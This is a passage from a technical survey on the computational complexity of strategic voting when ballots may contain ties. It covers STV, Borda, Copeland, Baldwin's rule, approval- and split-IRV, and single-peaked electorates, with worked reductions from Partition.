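An STV election built from the list 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 shows how this works. The three large ballots weigh 100 each, another sincere voter of weight 31 submits h > p > b, and the manipulators have weights 6, 10, 12, 16 and 20. Before the manipulators vote, h has 131 first places, and p and b have 100 each. The manipulators' weights are all even, so p and b each need at least 32 more to pass h. The coalition weighs 64, so it must split equally. If the members with weights 12 and 20 rank p first and the others rank b first, p and b have 132 votes each and h is eliminated with 131. All of h's votes move to p, who beats b by 263 to 132. If the split is uneven,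 h survives the first round and p cannot win.

Plurality with runoff holds a second round between the two candidates with the most first places. With three candidates, it works the same way as STV, so manipulating it is also NP-complete.

### Two ballots and the majority graph

For Copeland, a single tied ballot can succeed where every strict ballot fails, as earlier examples showed. The *majority graph* of a set of ballots has an arrow from a to b if more voters prefer a to b than b to a. For two manipulators, however, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that their two ballots can produce a given majority graph as weak orders exactly when they can as strict rankings.

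One direction is immediate because a strict ranking is also a weak order. For the other direction, we break the ties on each ballot by the order on the other ballot. If both ballots tie the same two candidates, we rank them alphabetically on the first ballot and in reverse alphabetical order on the second.

Suppose the two ballots are a ~ b > c ~ d and c > a ~ b > d. The second ballot ranks c above d, so the first breaks its tie between c and d the same way. Both ballots tie a and b, so the first now ranks a above b and the second ranks b above a. The new ballots are a > b > c > d and c > b > a > d. Before and after the change, a, b and c tie one another in pairwise contests and each beats d.

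Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra conclude from this theorem that Copeland manipulation by two unweighted voters with weak orders is NP-complete for every rational α except ½. They argue that the proofs for strict rankings depend only on the majority graph.

The theorem alone does not justify this step, because it concerns only the two manipulators' ballots. Suppose one manipulator ranks a above b and the other ties them. Their ballots favour a by one vote before the replacement and by two after it. If b leads a by two votes among the sincere voters, the replacement turns b's win into a tie.

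Two manipulators can sometimes gain from this difference. Suppose that among the sincere voters a ties with b, b ties with c, and c leads a by two votes. If the manipulators submit p > a > b > c and p > a ~ b ~ c, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by one vote, so each rival gets one point from these contests. Two strict ballots cannot produce this cycle, because both would have to rank a > b > c for a to beat b and b to beat c, and a would then tie with c. If α is greater than ½, any two strict ballots give some rival more than one point.

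That extra fraction of a point can change the result. Suppose there are two more candidates who lose to a, b and c but beat p, and p beats a, b and c, all by large margins. Then p scores 3, and a, b and c each score 2 plus their points from the cycle. So p is a co-winner with tied ballots but not with strict ones.

A different way of breaking ties avoids the problem if the sincere margins are all even and no two rivals are level among the sincere voters. The two manipulators lose nothing by ranking p alone in first place. They can then change the result between two rivals only if both strictly prefer the one who trails by two votes, which produces a tie. Each manipulator can break ties by the reverse of the other's order, and the two can use opposite alphabetical orders for pairs tied on both ballots. Pairs on which both manipulators strictly agree stay as they are, and the new ballots cancel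 out on every other pair, so every contest has the same result as before.

If a reduction meets these conditions, the hardness result it proves also holds for weak orders. The corollary's one-sentence justification does not discuss elections with tied rivals.

The case α = ½ still appears to be open, even for strict rankings. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) lists two-manipulator hardness for every rational α from 0 to 1 except ½, and no later result seems to settle that case. In the proofs in the 2008 paper by Faliszewski and colleagues, the manipulators turn wins into ties. When a's win over b becomes a tie, a loses 1 − α points and b gains α points. The proof for α below ½ is quite different from the proof for α above it because it matters which of these amounts is larger, and at ½ they are equal.

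According to Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, unweighted manipulation by intransitive voters is in P for α = 0, ½ and 1, and NP-complete for all other values. This does not settle the case of ½ for ordinary voters, because manipulation by ordinary voters is hard for α = 0 and 1.

### Equal first ranks under STV

The STV replacement depends on the ballot supporting one candidate at a time. When voters may rank several candidates equal first, it can fail under both of the counting methods that Delemazure and Peters study. Both are versions of instant-runoff voting (IRV), which is STV with a single winner. Approval-IRV gives each tied candidate a full vote, and Split-IRV gives each an equal share of one vote. Split-IRV is already in use. Delemazure and Peters report that the John Muir Trust adopted its multi-winner form for trustee elections in 1998, and the London Mathematical Society followed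 in 1999.

Under Approval-IRV, a tied ballot can elect a candidate whom no strict ballot can elect. Suppose six sincere voters submit p > a > b, six submit a > b > p, seven submit b > p > a, and one manipulator has weight 2.

| Manipulator's ballot | First round: p, a, b | Result |
|---|---|---|
| p first | 8, 6, 7 | a goes out, b beats p by 13 to 8 |
| a first | 6, 8, 7 | p goes out, a beats b by 14 to 7 |
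| b first | 6, 6, 9 | p or a goes out, and p loses either way |
| p ~ a > b | 8, 8, 7 | b goes out, p beats a by 15 to 8 |

p can beat a but not b in the last round, so the manipulator needs b to go out first. This requires extra votes for both p and a. A strict ballot can help only one of them in the first round, but the tied ballot gives both of them two votes.

Under Split-IRV, the same ballot gives p and a one vote each, which leaves all three candidates on 7. If the manipulator's weight is 3 instead of 2, p and a have 7.5 each, b is eliminated and p wins. Every strict ballot still fails. However, two manipulators of equal weight who both submit p ~ a > b could get the same result under Split-IRV by submitting p > a > b and a > p > b instead. This does not work under Approval-IRV, because each tied ballot counts in full for both p and a.

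Delemazure and Peters prove that under Approval-IRV, if p wins and a voter who ranks p alone moves it up to join the group just above, p still wins. This is because the move takes no votes from any other candidate in any round. Ties are therefore fairly safe for a strategic voter. For example, whenever the ballot a > p > b elects p, the ballot p ~ a > b does too. Delemazure and Peters also note that ranking p alone on top can still be a successful manipulation in some elections. So with three candidates, a coalition supporting p has to decide which members rank p alone in first place and which tie it with a rival.

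That choice can be hard when the voters have weights. There seems to be no published result on the complexity of manipulating Approval-IRV, but a short reduction from Partition shows that the weighted problem is NP-complete with three candidates. For a list of numbers with sum 2K, the sincere ballots are p > a > b with weight 8K, a > b > p with weight 6K, b > p > a with weight 2K, and b > a > p with weight 6K − 1. The coalition has one manipulator for each number on the list, with twice that number as its weight, so its total weight is 4K.

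1. If a goes out first, b has at least 14K − 1 votes in the last round and p has at most 12K. p can therefore win only if b goes out first.
2. In the first round, b leads a by 2K − 1 among the sincere voters. A manipulator reduces this lead only by ranking a first, alone or tied with p. Let X be the total weight of the manipulators who do so. Because all the weights are even, X must be at least 2K.
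3. In the last round, a leads p by 2K − 1 among the sincere voters. The manipulators counted in X do not rank p above a, so at best they leave this lead unchanged. The others can reduce it by at most 4K − X, so X can be at most 2K.
4. X must therefore be exactly 2K, which is half the coalition's weight.

If the list has an equal split, one half of the coalition votes p ~ a > b and the other half votes p > a > b. With the list 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, the members with weights 12 and 20 can cast the tied ballot. The first-round totals are 192 for p, 128 for a and 127 for b, and p beats a by 224 to 223 in the last round. If the manipulators had to submit strict ballots, p could never win an election of this kind, because those who ranked a first would add to a's lead over p in the last round, and X could be at most K.

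Both ballots in this reduction are bottom orders, so hardness does not require more general ties. The reduction does require weights. The complexity for a single unweighted voter with an unlimited number of candidates seems to be open under both Approval-IRV and Split-IRV.

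## Stopping a candidate from winning

A coalition can stop a candidate h from winning by getting any one rival to finish ahead of h, whereas electing p requires holding back every rival at once. Under most rules, the members can therefore all cast the same ballot, and they never face the even splits that make electing p hard. The exceptions are the elimination rules, where allowing tied rankings can make the problem computationally easier or harder.

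### Trying one rival at a time

For rules that score the candidates and elect the highest scorer, *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* gives this algorithm:

1. Pick a candidate c other than h.
2. Let every manipulator rank c first and h last, with the others in any order between them.
3. Count the votes. If c's score is higher than h's, the coalition has succeeded.
4. Otherwise try the next candidate. If all of them fail, h wins however the coalition votes.

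Step 4 is correct because if the manipulators can stop h, some set of their ballots makes a candidate c outscore h. Moving c to the top and h to the bottom of each of those ballots cannot lower c's score or raise h's, so the algorithm finds this c. With m candidates, it counts the votes at most m − 1 times. If a shared win for h also counts as success, c only has to match h's score.

Ties on the sincere ballots affect only how those ballots are scored. Suppose that in a four-candidate Borda election, sincere voters submit h > a > b ~ c with weight 5, b > a ~ h > c with weight 4 and c > h > a ~ b with weight 3. Two manipulators, of weights 1 and 3, want to stop h from winning. If both rank the same rival first and h last, that rival gains 12 points and h gains none. The table gives h's final score and the score each rival reaches when the manipulators rank it first.

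| Scheme | h | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min | 25 | 26 | 24 | 21 |
| Average | 27 | 29.5 | 28 | 23.5 |
| Max | 29 | 33 | 32 | 26 |
| Round-down | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |

Under min, only a can overtake h. Under round-down, any of the three can.

### Why ties don't help the manipulators

Menon and Larson prove that truncated ballots give a destructive coalition no extra power under any *score-monotone* rule that elects the highest scorer. They call a rule score-monotone if changing a ballot never lowers a candidate's score, as long as every candidate previously ranked below that candidate stays below it. The proof uses the replacement just described. It follows that weighted destructive manipulation with truncated ballots is in P for scoring rules, maximin and Copeland^α.

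The definition works for strict rankings but is too demanding when ballots contain ties. Candidate d has nobody below it on either a > b ~ c ~ d or a > b > c > d, so the definition requires that d's score not fall when a voter switches from the first ballot to the second. But under Borda with average, d's points fall from 1 to 0. Copeland has the same problem, because d loses ground against b and c. Also requiring that no new candidate moves above d fixes this. Scoring rules under min, max and average are then score-monotone, and so are maximin and Copeland^α. The proof still works, because a candidate alone in first place has everyone below it and nobody above it, and a candidate alone in last place has everyone above it and nobody below it.

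Round-down fails even the amended condition. With four candidates, a gets s2 points from the vote a > b > c ~ d but only s3 from a > b ~ c ~ d, although both votes rank a alone above the same three candidates. Under Borda, these scores are 2 and 1.

The corollary still holds for round-down. Under each of the four schemes, each candidate in a tied group receives either the score of one place or an average of several, so no ballot can give a candidate more than s1 points or fewer than sm. A strict ballot with c first and h last gives c s1 points and h sm points, so no other ballot gives c a larger lead over h. This argument does not rely on monotonicity, and it covers manipulators who may submit any weak order, with any weights and any number of candidates. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra study only constructive manipulation.

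Ties can even hurt a destructive coalition. If the two manipulators in the Borda example submit a > b ~ c ~ h, they stop h under min but fail under average, max and round-down. Under average, h gains 4 points and beats a 31 to 29.5. Under max, h gains 8 points and wins 37 to 33. Under round-down, a gains only 4 points and loses 17 to 13.

Bucklin voting shows the same contrast between constructive and destructive manipulation. The count starts with first places, then adds second places, and so on until some candidate appears on a majority of the ballots. If several candidates reach a majority at the same stage, the one on the most ballots wins. In fallback voting, a variant of Bucklin, voters rank only the candidates they approve of, and the most approved candidate wins if nobody reaches a majority. *Complexity of Manipulation, Bribery, and Campaign Management in Bucklin and Fallback Voting*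 (Faliszewski, Reisch and colleagues, 2013) shows that weighted constructive manipulation is NP-complete under Bucklin and in P under fallback. In the Bucklin reduction, the coalition has to divide its second places evenly between two rivals, whereas under fallback each manipulator can approve p alone. Destructive manipulation is in P under both rules, and the paper's Bucklin algorithm again ranks c first and h last.

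### When eliminations decide the result

Ranking c first and h last is not enough under elimination rules, because whether h wins may depend on who is eliminated earlier. Conitzer and colleagues' reduction for STV illustrates this difficulty. For the list 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, sincere voters submit a > h > b with weight 96, b > h > a with weight 96, and h > a > b with weight 127. The manipulators have weights 6, 10, 12, 16 and 20, a total of 64.

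If all the coalition members rank a first, b goes out with 96 votes. Those votes move to h, who beats a by 223 to 160. Ranking b first fails the same way. The coalition can succeed only if h goes out in the first round, so both a and b must pass 127 votes. Each needs at least 32 more, which requires splitting the coalition's weight evenly. The members with weights 12 and 20 can rank a first while the others rank b first, and h goes out with 127 votes against 128 each for a and b. A truncated ballot also supports only one candidate at a time, so the reduction works for truncated ballots.

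Menon and Larson extend the hardness result to the elimination version of every three-candidate scoring rule except veto, with truncated ballots counted under min. They start from the previous section's lowest-score problem, which asks whether a coalition can give h the lowest score in a single round, and add six sincere ballots to the election. The table gives scores in multiples of L, a weight greater than the combined weight of all the original voters and manipulators. Last place scores 0.

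| Added ballot | Weight | a | b | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a > h > b | L | s1 | 0 | s2 |
| h > a > b | 2L | 2s2 | 0 | 2s1 |
| b > h > a | L | 0 | s1 | s2 |
| h > b > a | 2L | 0 | 2s2 | 2s1 |
| a > b ~ h | 3L | 3s1 | 0 | 0 |
| b > a ~ h | 3L | 0 | 3s1 | 0 |
| Total | 12L | 4s1 + 2s2 | 4s1 + 2s2 | 4s1 + 2s2 |

The added ballots give the three candidates equal scores, so the original voters and the coalition decide who is eliminated first. If a is eliminated first, the ballot a > b ~ h ranks nobody still in the race and is no longer counted. Among the other added ballots, h leads b by 5L to 4L, and the original voters and the coalition have too little weight to close the gap. If b is eliminated first, h beats a by the same margin. The coalition can therefore stop h exactly when it can give h the lowest score in the original election.

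### Baldwin's rule

The two tied ballots in this construction are essential for Baldwin's rule, the elimination version of Borda. *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* (2011) notes that Baldwin's rule always elects a candidate who beats every other head-to-head, if there is one. When all ballots are strict, a candidate's Borda score is its total support in head-to-head contests. With three candidates, one who beats both others must therefore score above average, so the three scores cannot be equal. The ballots a > b ~ h and b > a ~ h make equal scores possible because, under min, each gives out two points instead of three.

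If every ballot is strict, destructive manipulation of Baldwin's rule with three candidates is easy, even for weighted coalitions. Suppose some ballots stop h. There are two cases:

- **h goes out first.** Its score is then at most average, so at least one rival, say b, does at least as well as h in their head-to-head contest. Let all the manipulators vote b > a > h instead. This does not lower b's score or raise h's, so b does not go out first. Either h does, or a does and b beats h.
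- **A rival goes out first, say a, and b then beats h.** Let all the manipulators vote b > h > a. This does not lower b's score or raise a's, so again b does not go out first. Either a does and b beats h, or h does.

A fixed tie-breaking order settles any equal scores, so the coalition needs to test only four ballots, with every member casting the same one: b > a > h, b > h > a, a > b > h and a > h > b.

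Under Baldwin's rule, stopping h is in P when the sincere voters must rank every candidate, but NP-complete when they may truncate their ballots. The hardness comes from the sincere voters' ties, because the completion argument in the previous section shows that the manipulators gain nothing by truncating their own ballots.

For the other rules in the theorem, strict ballots can replace the six added ones, so the problem is NP-complete even without ties. With scores 4, 3, 0, for example, suppose the ballots h > a > b and h > b > a have weight 7 each, and a > b > h and b > a > h have weight 5 each. All three candidates then have 56 points, but h beats each rival head to head by 14 to 10. A similar set of ballots exists whenever second place is worth more than half as much as first. If it is worth less than half, as under plurality, h can be placed second on more ballots instead.

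Destructive manipulation of eliminate(veto) remains easy for any fixed number of candidates. The algorithm searches elimination orders as in the constructive case, but now tries every order in which h is not the last candidate left. Constructive manipulation is easy only if p must win alone. In the co-winner model, it is NP-complete with three candidates, with or without truncation, according to *Complexity of Manipulation in Elections with Top-truncated Ballots*.

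### Equal first ranks

Delemazure and Peters did not study strategic voting under their two versions of instant-runoff voting, but they suggest that the versions may differ in how often it helps the voters who try it. The versions do differ in the complexity of stopping a candidate from winning. There seems to be no published result on this, but two short arguments settle the case of three candidates and a weighted coalition.

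The problem is NP-complete without ties but in P under Approval-IRV, which gives every candidate tied at the top a full vote. If the manipulators can get h eliminated first, they can do so by all voting a ~ b > h, which gives both rivals as many votes as possible and h none. If they can get a eliminated first and b then beats h, they can all vote b > a > h. This doesn't lower b's first-round total or raise a's, so b still survives the first round, and the whole coalition supports b if b faces h in the final round. The case where b is eliminated first is the same with a and b swapped, so the coalition needs to test only three ballots. In the STV election above, a ~ b > h stops h even if the weights have no equal split.

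The problem remains NP-complete under Split-IRV, which divides one vote among the tied candidates. The reduction is from the fixed-difference problem used earlier for average scoring. For a list of numbers that sum to 2K, the sincere ballots are h > a > b with weight 13K, a > h > b with weight 7K + 1, and b > h > a with weight 11K + 1. The manipulators' weights are four times the numbers in the list.

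1. If a or b goes out first, h picks up that candidate's sincere votes and wins the last round. The coalition must therefore eliminate h first.
2. The manipulators may as well leave h out of the top group. Each then adds an even number of votes to a and to b, so a needs at least 6K more votes to pass h, and b needs at least 2K.
3. The coalition has 8K votes to give, so both numbers must be exact. The members who rank a first must outweigh those who rank b first by 4K, which is a difference of K on the original list. The rest can tie a and b.

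For the list 1, 2, 9, the sincere ballots ranking h, a and b first have weights 78, 43 and 67, and the manipulators have weights 4, 8 and 36. If the heaviest manipulator ranks a first and the other two rank b first, a and b have 79 votes each and h is eliminated with 78. The list 1, 1, 8 has no solution, so h wins. If the sincere ballots instead read b > p > a, a > b > p and p > a > b, with the same weights in that order, p wins exactly when b is eliminated first. Constructive manipulation is therefore also NP-complete.

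### Constructive and destructive manipulation compared

The table covers weighted coalitions in elections with three candidates, except for the constructive results for maximin and Bucklin, which are for four candidates. "Ties" means truncated ballots, except in the last two rows, where it means ballots that rank candidates as tied for first.

| Rule | p to win, strict | p to win, ties | h to lose, strict | h to lose, ties |
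|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, min | NP-complete | P | P | P |
| Borda, average or round-down | NP-complete | NP-complete | P | P |
| Copeland^α, α < 1, co-winner | NP-complete | NP-complete | P | P |
| Maximin, supporter count | NP-complete | P | P | P |
| Bucklin; fallback with ties | NP-complete | P | P | P |
| STV | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Baldwin | NP-complete | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
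| Eliminate(veto), p must win alone | P | P | P | P |
| Approval-IRV | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | P |
| Split-IRV | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The algorithm for weighted voters also handles unweighted coalitions under score-based rules. Elimination rules are also easy to manipulate with an unweighted coalition when the number of candidates is fixed. When the number of candidates is unlimited, papers on elimination rules, such as *Eliminating the Weakest Link*, focus on electing p with strict ballots. There seems to be no published result on stopping h in such elections when voters may submit weak orders, even for a single manipulator.

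## Voters ordered along a left-right axis

In the elections considered so far, voters could rank the candidates in any order. Political scientists often assume that the candidates lie on a common left-right axis and that each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. This assumption makes many hard manipulation problems easy when rankings are strict. If voters can rank candidates as tied, it does so only when certain ties are forbidden, and researchers disagree about which ties to allow.

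### Strict rankings on an axis

Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948. Each voter ranks the candidates on either side of their favourite, called the peak, from nearest to furthest, but may interleave the two sides freely. On the axis a, b, c, d, e, the ballot c > d > b > a > e is single-peaked, but c > a > b > d > e is not, because it ranks a above b although b is closer to c. Equivalently, of any three candidates, the middle one on the axis is never ranked last. With three candidates, four of the six strict rankings are single-peaked, and with four candidates, eight of the 24 are.

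Most research on manipulation follows a model that Toby Walsh proposed in 2007. In this model, the axis is part of the input because everyone knows it, and the manipulators must also cast ballots that fit it.

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009), in *The Shield that Never Was*, showed that manipulation can become easier when voters are ordered along an axis. For example, manipulation by a weighted coalition in three-candidate Borda is NP-complete without an axis. If the axis is a, p, b, where p is the coalition's preferred candidate, no ballot consistent with the axis ranks p last. Every ballot therefore gives p at least half as many points as it gives a and b together, so at most one rival can be ahead of p. If that rival is a, the whole coalition votes p > b > a, which gives a nothing and cannot lift b above p. If p is at the end of the axis, only one ballot ranks it first.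 In both cases the coalition does not need to split its weight between different ballots, so the election cannot encode Partition.

The argument works whenever second place is worth at least half as much as first, taking last place as 0. With scores 3, 1, 0 it fails, because p can trail both rivals. Suppose sincere voters submit a > p > b and b > p > a with weight 80 each, giving each rival 240 points and p 160. A coalition with weights 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, as before, raises p to 256 by ranking p first. For p to win, each rival can then gain at most 16 points, so the coalition must split its weight evenly between ranking a second and ranking b second. For three candidates, Faliszewski and colleagues proved that manipulation is NP-complete exactly when second place is worth something but less than half of first. Brandt and colleagues later classified the scoring rules for every fixed number of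 candidates.

Some problems stay hard. Borda is NP-complete again with four single-peaked candidates, and Walsh had already shown that STV is NP-complete with three, whether the coalition wants to elect p or to stop h. Adding candidates can also make a problem easier, as with the rule mentioned earlier under which each voter vetoes three of them:

- With five candidates, a ballot gives a point to two neighbours on the axis. Anyone who supports p must also support the candidate on its left or the one on its right, and the coalition may have to divide its weight equally between them.
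- With seven or more, a ballot gives points to an unbroken run covering more than half of the axis. The run always includes the middle candidate, who never loses a point, so p can be a co-winner only if no sincere voter vetoed it. A slightly different argument shows that six candidates are easy too.

Single-peaked voters could avoid manipulation by electing the median of their favourite candidates, since no voter would gain from misreporting a favourite. Faliszewski and colleagues argue that real electorates usually cannot change their voting rule just because their preferences are single-peaked.

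The complexity of manipulating Borda elections with single-peaked voters has been open for over a decade, according to *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (2025). This must refer to unweighted coalitions, because the weighted problem is hard even with four candidates. The results below all concern weighted coalitions.

### Four ways to fit ties to an axis

Single-peakedness has one definition for strict rankings and four for ballots with ties. The four definitions differ in where they allow ties. The example ballots all use the axis a, b, c, d, e.

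| Version | Ties allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (Black) | Two candidates on opposite sides of a single peak | c > b ~ d > a > e |
| Single-plateaued (Black) | As above, and neighbours on the axis may share first place | b ~ c > d > a > e |
| Outside options (Cantala, 2004) | As in the standard version near the peak, with every candidate outside that stretch tied for last | c > b > a ~ d ~ e |
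| Possibly single-peaked (Lackner, 2014) | Anywhere, if some way of breaking the ties gives a single-peaked strict ranking | a ~ b > c ~ d > e |

Every ballot that fits the standard version also fits the other three. For truncated ballots, the last two versions are equivalent.

Under the standard version, two candidates tied for last must be on opposite sides of the peak, so a voter can omit at most the two candidates at the ends of the axis. On a five-candidate axis, a vote that ranks only c violates the standard and single-plateaued versions but satisfies the other two.

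A computer can quickly find an axis that fits a set of ballots with ties, or show that none exists. Fitzsimmons and Lackner (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates*, give an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the number of voters and the square of the number of candidates. They ran it on all 379 sets of complete rankings with ties that were then in PrefLib, an online library of preference data. None met even the most permissive version of the condition, possible single-peakedness. A single unusual voter can rule out an axis, so the results in this section describe idealised electorates.

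### Borda becomes hard again

In 2015, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra gave the first examples of natural rules for which manipulation becomes harder when ballots may contain ties. Narodytska and Walsh had shown this only for the artificial version of Borda described earlier. The new examples use three-candidate Borda, truncated ballots and Lackner's version of single-peakedness.

The proof for max scoring is the shortest. It starts from a list of numbers with sum 2K and uses the axis a, p, b:

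1. One sincere voter of weight 3K submits a > p ~ b, and another of weight 3K submits b > p ~ a. Under max, each ballot gives its favourite 2 points and both of the others 1 point, so a and b have 9K points each and p has 6K.
2. The manipulators' weights are the numbers on the list. They may as well all rank p first, which brings p to 10K.
3. Each rival can then gain at most K points.
4. The ballots p > a > b and p > b > a each give one rival a point per unit of weight. The ballot p > a ~ b gives a point to both.
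5. The coalition therefore hands out at least 2K points, which is exactly the number the rivals can absorb. Nobody can cast the tied ballot, and each of the strict ballots must receive weight K.

For the list 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, the sincere voters weigh 48 each, the rivals a and b start with 144 points each, and p starts with 96. If the members with weights 6 and 10 vote p > a > b and the others vote p > b > a, all three candidates finish with 160.

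The sincere voters' ties make the problem hard. On this axis, the manipulators' ballots p > a > b, p > b > a and p > a ~ b fit all four versions, but the ballot a > p ~ b fits only the last two. In the standard version, a voter whose favourite is a must rank p above b. Each such ballot helps p against b, so p cannot trail both rivals. Under max, the ballot a > p ~ b gives b the same point as p, so p falls behind a without gaining on b.

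Narodytska and Walsh's reduction for round-down, from the section on reductions, also works when voters are ordered along an axis. Its sincere voters rank only a or only b, and these ballots fit the axis a, p, b. Under min, manipulation stays easy, because p > a ~ b is still a best ballot and fits the axis.

The proof for average scoring again requires the fixed-difference problem. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved this case for Borda by giving more weight to the voters who rank only *a* than to those who rank only *b*.

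### Other scoring rules and Copeland

Menon and Larson extended these results to all three-candidate scoring rules. Under the average method, the same sincere ballots work for every rule except plurality. For a list of numbers with sum 2K, these ballots are a > p ~ b with weight 8K, b > p ~ a with weight 8K, p > b > a with weight 3K, and p > a > b with weight K. There is one manipulator for each number on the list, with weight twice that number.

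If every manipulator ranks p first, a can gain at most 3K times the score for second place and b at most K times that score. The manipulators have to give out exactly 4K times that score, so the weight supporting a must exceed the weight supporting b by 2K, which is a difference of K on the original list. With the list 1, 2, 9, the manipulator with weight 18 votes p > a > b and the manipulators with weights 2 and 4 vote p > b > a.

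Round-down needs three constructions, depending on how many points second place gets. One of them has p at the end of the axis, where manipulation with strict ballots is trivial. For example, with scores 3, 2, 0, the axis p, a, b and the list 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, the sincere ballots are a > b > p, b > a > p, b > a ~ p and p > a ~ b, each with weight 16. The only ballots that rank p alone in first place are p > a > b and p > a ~ b, so the coalition has to decide how many members should rank a and b as tied.

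| Ballots | p | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere ballots only | 32 | 80 | 112 |
| All manipulators vote p > a > b | 128 | 144 | 112 |
| All manipulators vote p > a ~ b | 96 | 80 | 112 |
| Half the weight votes each way | 112 | 112 | 112 |

Any other division leaves p behind a or b. Under the standard version, a voter with peak p cannot tie a and b because both are on the same side of p, so this choice would not exist.

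With truncated ballots, Menon and Larson's classification of three-candidate scoring rules is the same whether or not voters are ordered along an axis, so the axis no longer makes any of these rules easier to manipulate.

Copeland^α with α below 1 follows the same pattern. Yang showed in 2015 that weighted manipulation is easy when voters are single-peaked and submit strict rankings, but Menon and Larson proved it NP-complete for three candidates with truncated ballots. For the list 1, 2, 9 and the axis a, p, b, the sincere voters cast a > p ~ b with weight 36, b > p ~ a with weight 36, and p > a > b with weight 12. The manipulators have weights 2, 4 and 18.

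If all coalition members rank p first, p ties with each rival at 36 votes to 36. Because α is below 1, a and b must then also tie for p to win. Candidate a leads b by 48 to 36 among the sincere voters, so the coalition must give b 12 more votes than a. The member with weight 18 votes p > b > a and the other two vote p > a > b. This election could not arise with strict single-peaked ballots. Everyone who preferred a to p would prefer p to b, so p could tie with both rivals only if no voter ranked p first.

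### Eliminate(veto) and the missing ballot

Without a left-right axis, eliminate(veto) is easy to manipulate for any fixed number of candidates if the coalition's preferred candidate p must be the only winner, because all the manipulators can cast the same vote, the reverse of an elimination order.

When voters are single-peaked and submit strict rankings, the coalition can still rank the candidates in reverse order of elimination. Only the two candidates at the ends of the axis can come last on any ballot, so one of them is eliminated first. The next to be eliminated is at an end of the shortened axis, and so on, so reversing the order of elimination always gives a single-peaked ranking. The coalition only has to try each single-peaked ranking that starts with p.

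Truncated ballots allow a candidate in the middle to be eliminated first. On the axis a, b, p, a voter who ranks only a ties b and p for last, and under min the ballot counts against both. Suppose the coalition needs b to be eliminated first and p to beat a afterwards. Its best ballot would be p > a > b, which counts against b alone, but no voter may cast it because b is between a and p. The only ballots that count against b are p > a ~ b, which also counts against a, and a > b ~ p, which also counts against p.

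Menon and Larson used this conflict to build a reduction from Partition. For the list 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, the manipulators' weights are the numbers on the list, which total 32. The sincere ballots are b > p > a with weight 18, b > a > p with weight 15, a > b > p with weight 1, p > a ~ b with weight 2 and a > b ~ p with weight 3.

1. The sincere ballots give a 19 points, b 34 and p 20.
2. If a goes out first, p can at best tie with b at 34 votes each, so it cannot win alone. Candidate b must go out first.
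3. For that, a must gain at least 16 points on b, and p at least 15. This leaves no room for a ballot that gives b a point. Weight 16 or 17 must go on a > b ~ p, and the rest on p > a ~ b.
4. In the last round, a weight of 16 gives p a win by 36 votes to 35. With 17, a wins by the same score.

The coalition therefore succeeds exactly when it can split its weight equally. If the axis did not restrict its votes, all its members could vote p > a > b, eliminating b and electing p by 52 votes to 19.

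### Restored protection and a conjecture

Menon and Larson welcome these results. In their view, truncated voting lets voters stop early if they cannot or do not want to rank everyone, and it also restores the computational protection that single-peakedness removes. They published the first version of the paper as *Reinstating Combinatorial Protections for Manipulation and Bribery* (2015).

How much protection returns depends on the voting rule and the scheme for scoring ties. With min scoring, truncation can remove a protection that single-peakedness leaves in place. For example, with scores 3, 1, 0, manipulation is NP-complete when single-peaked voters submit strict rankings, but under min the manipulators can all vote p > a ~ b.

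Menon and Larson also constructed a rule that defines scores directly for truncated ballots, so that their example would not depend on choosing a scheme. With m candidates, the candidate in place i gets m − i points for each candidate ranked below it, and unranked candidates get none. With three candidates, a complete ballot gives 4, 1 and 0 points, and manipulation with these scores is hard on an axis. But the ballot p > a ~ b gives 4 points to p and none to the rivals.

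The result for eliminate(veto) is relevant to a conjecture of Faliszewski and colleagues. Restricting voters to an axis can in principle make manipulation harder, because it may remove a ballot that would have been certain to work. Faliszewski and colleagues built an artificial rule on approval ballots for which manipulation by three unweighted voters goes from easy to NP-complete in this way. They conjectured that no existing, natural rule would behave like it.

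With truncated ballots, manipulating eliminate(veto) is in P without an axis but NP-complete with one. Menon and Larson present this as a counterexample to the conjecture, while acknowledging that the conjecture concerned only complete ballots. Their result does not refute it for those ballots. The counterexample also requires p to win alone, because in the co-winner model the problem is NP-complete even without an axis.

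### The dispute over which ties to allow

Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra replied in 2016 that Lackner's version, which they had used for their own 2015 results, and the version with outside options were both nonstandard. They studied the standard and single-plateaued versions instead, and found that complexity did not rise under either one for any of the rules they considered. The table compares the results for three candidates and weighted coalitions.

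| Rule | Ties, no axis | Axis, strict rankings | Axis, standard or single-plateaued ties | Axis, truncated ballots with outside options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, max, average or round-down | NP-complete | P | P | NP-complete |
| Borda, min | P | P | P | P |
| Veto, average | NP-complete | P | P | NP-complete |
| Copeland^α, α < 1, co-winner | NP-complete | P | P | NP-complete |
| Eliminate(veto), p must win alone | P | P | P | NP-complete |

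Their theorem for scoring rules covers more cases than the table. For any fixed number of candidates, if weighted manipulation is easy with single-peaked strict rankings, it is also easy with standard or single-plateaued ties under all four schemes. The reason is the same as for strict ballots. On the axis a, p, b, ties add the ballot p > a ~ b, and the single-plateaued version also allows a ~ p > b and p ~ b > a. None of these ballots puts p last, so under Borda p still gets at least half as many points as a and b together, and they cannot both score higher than p.

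The Copeland proof replaces each ballot with two strict ballots of the same weight, one breaking every tie from left to right and the other from right to left. Every head-to-head margin doubles, so the results stay the same. Both new ballots are single-peaked if the original was single-plateaued, so Yang's result for strict rankings applies. The replacement fails for preferences that are single-peaked with outside options. For example, breaking the tie in a > p ~ b both ways gives a > p > b and a > b > p, and the second is not single-peaked on the axis a, p, b.

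The disagreement is therefore about whether a voter may be indifferent among all distant candidates. One argument for allowing this is that people who rank one or two favourites and stop are casting such ballots. The standard version excludes nearly all of these voters, but a model of elections with short ballots should include them.

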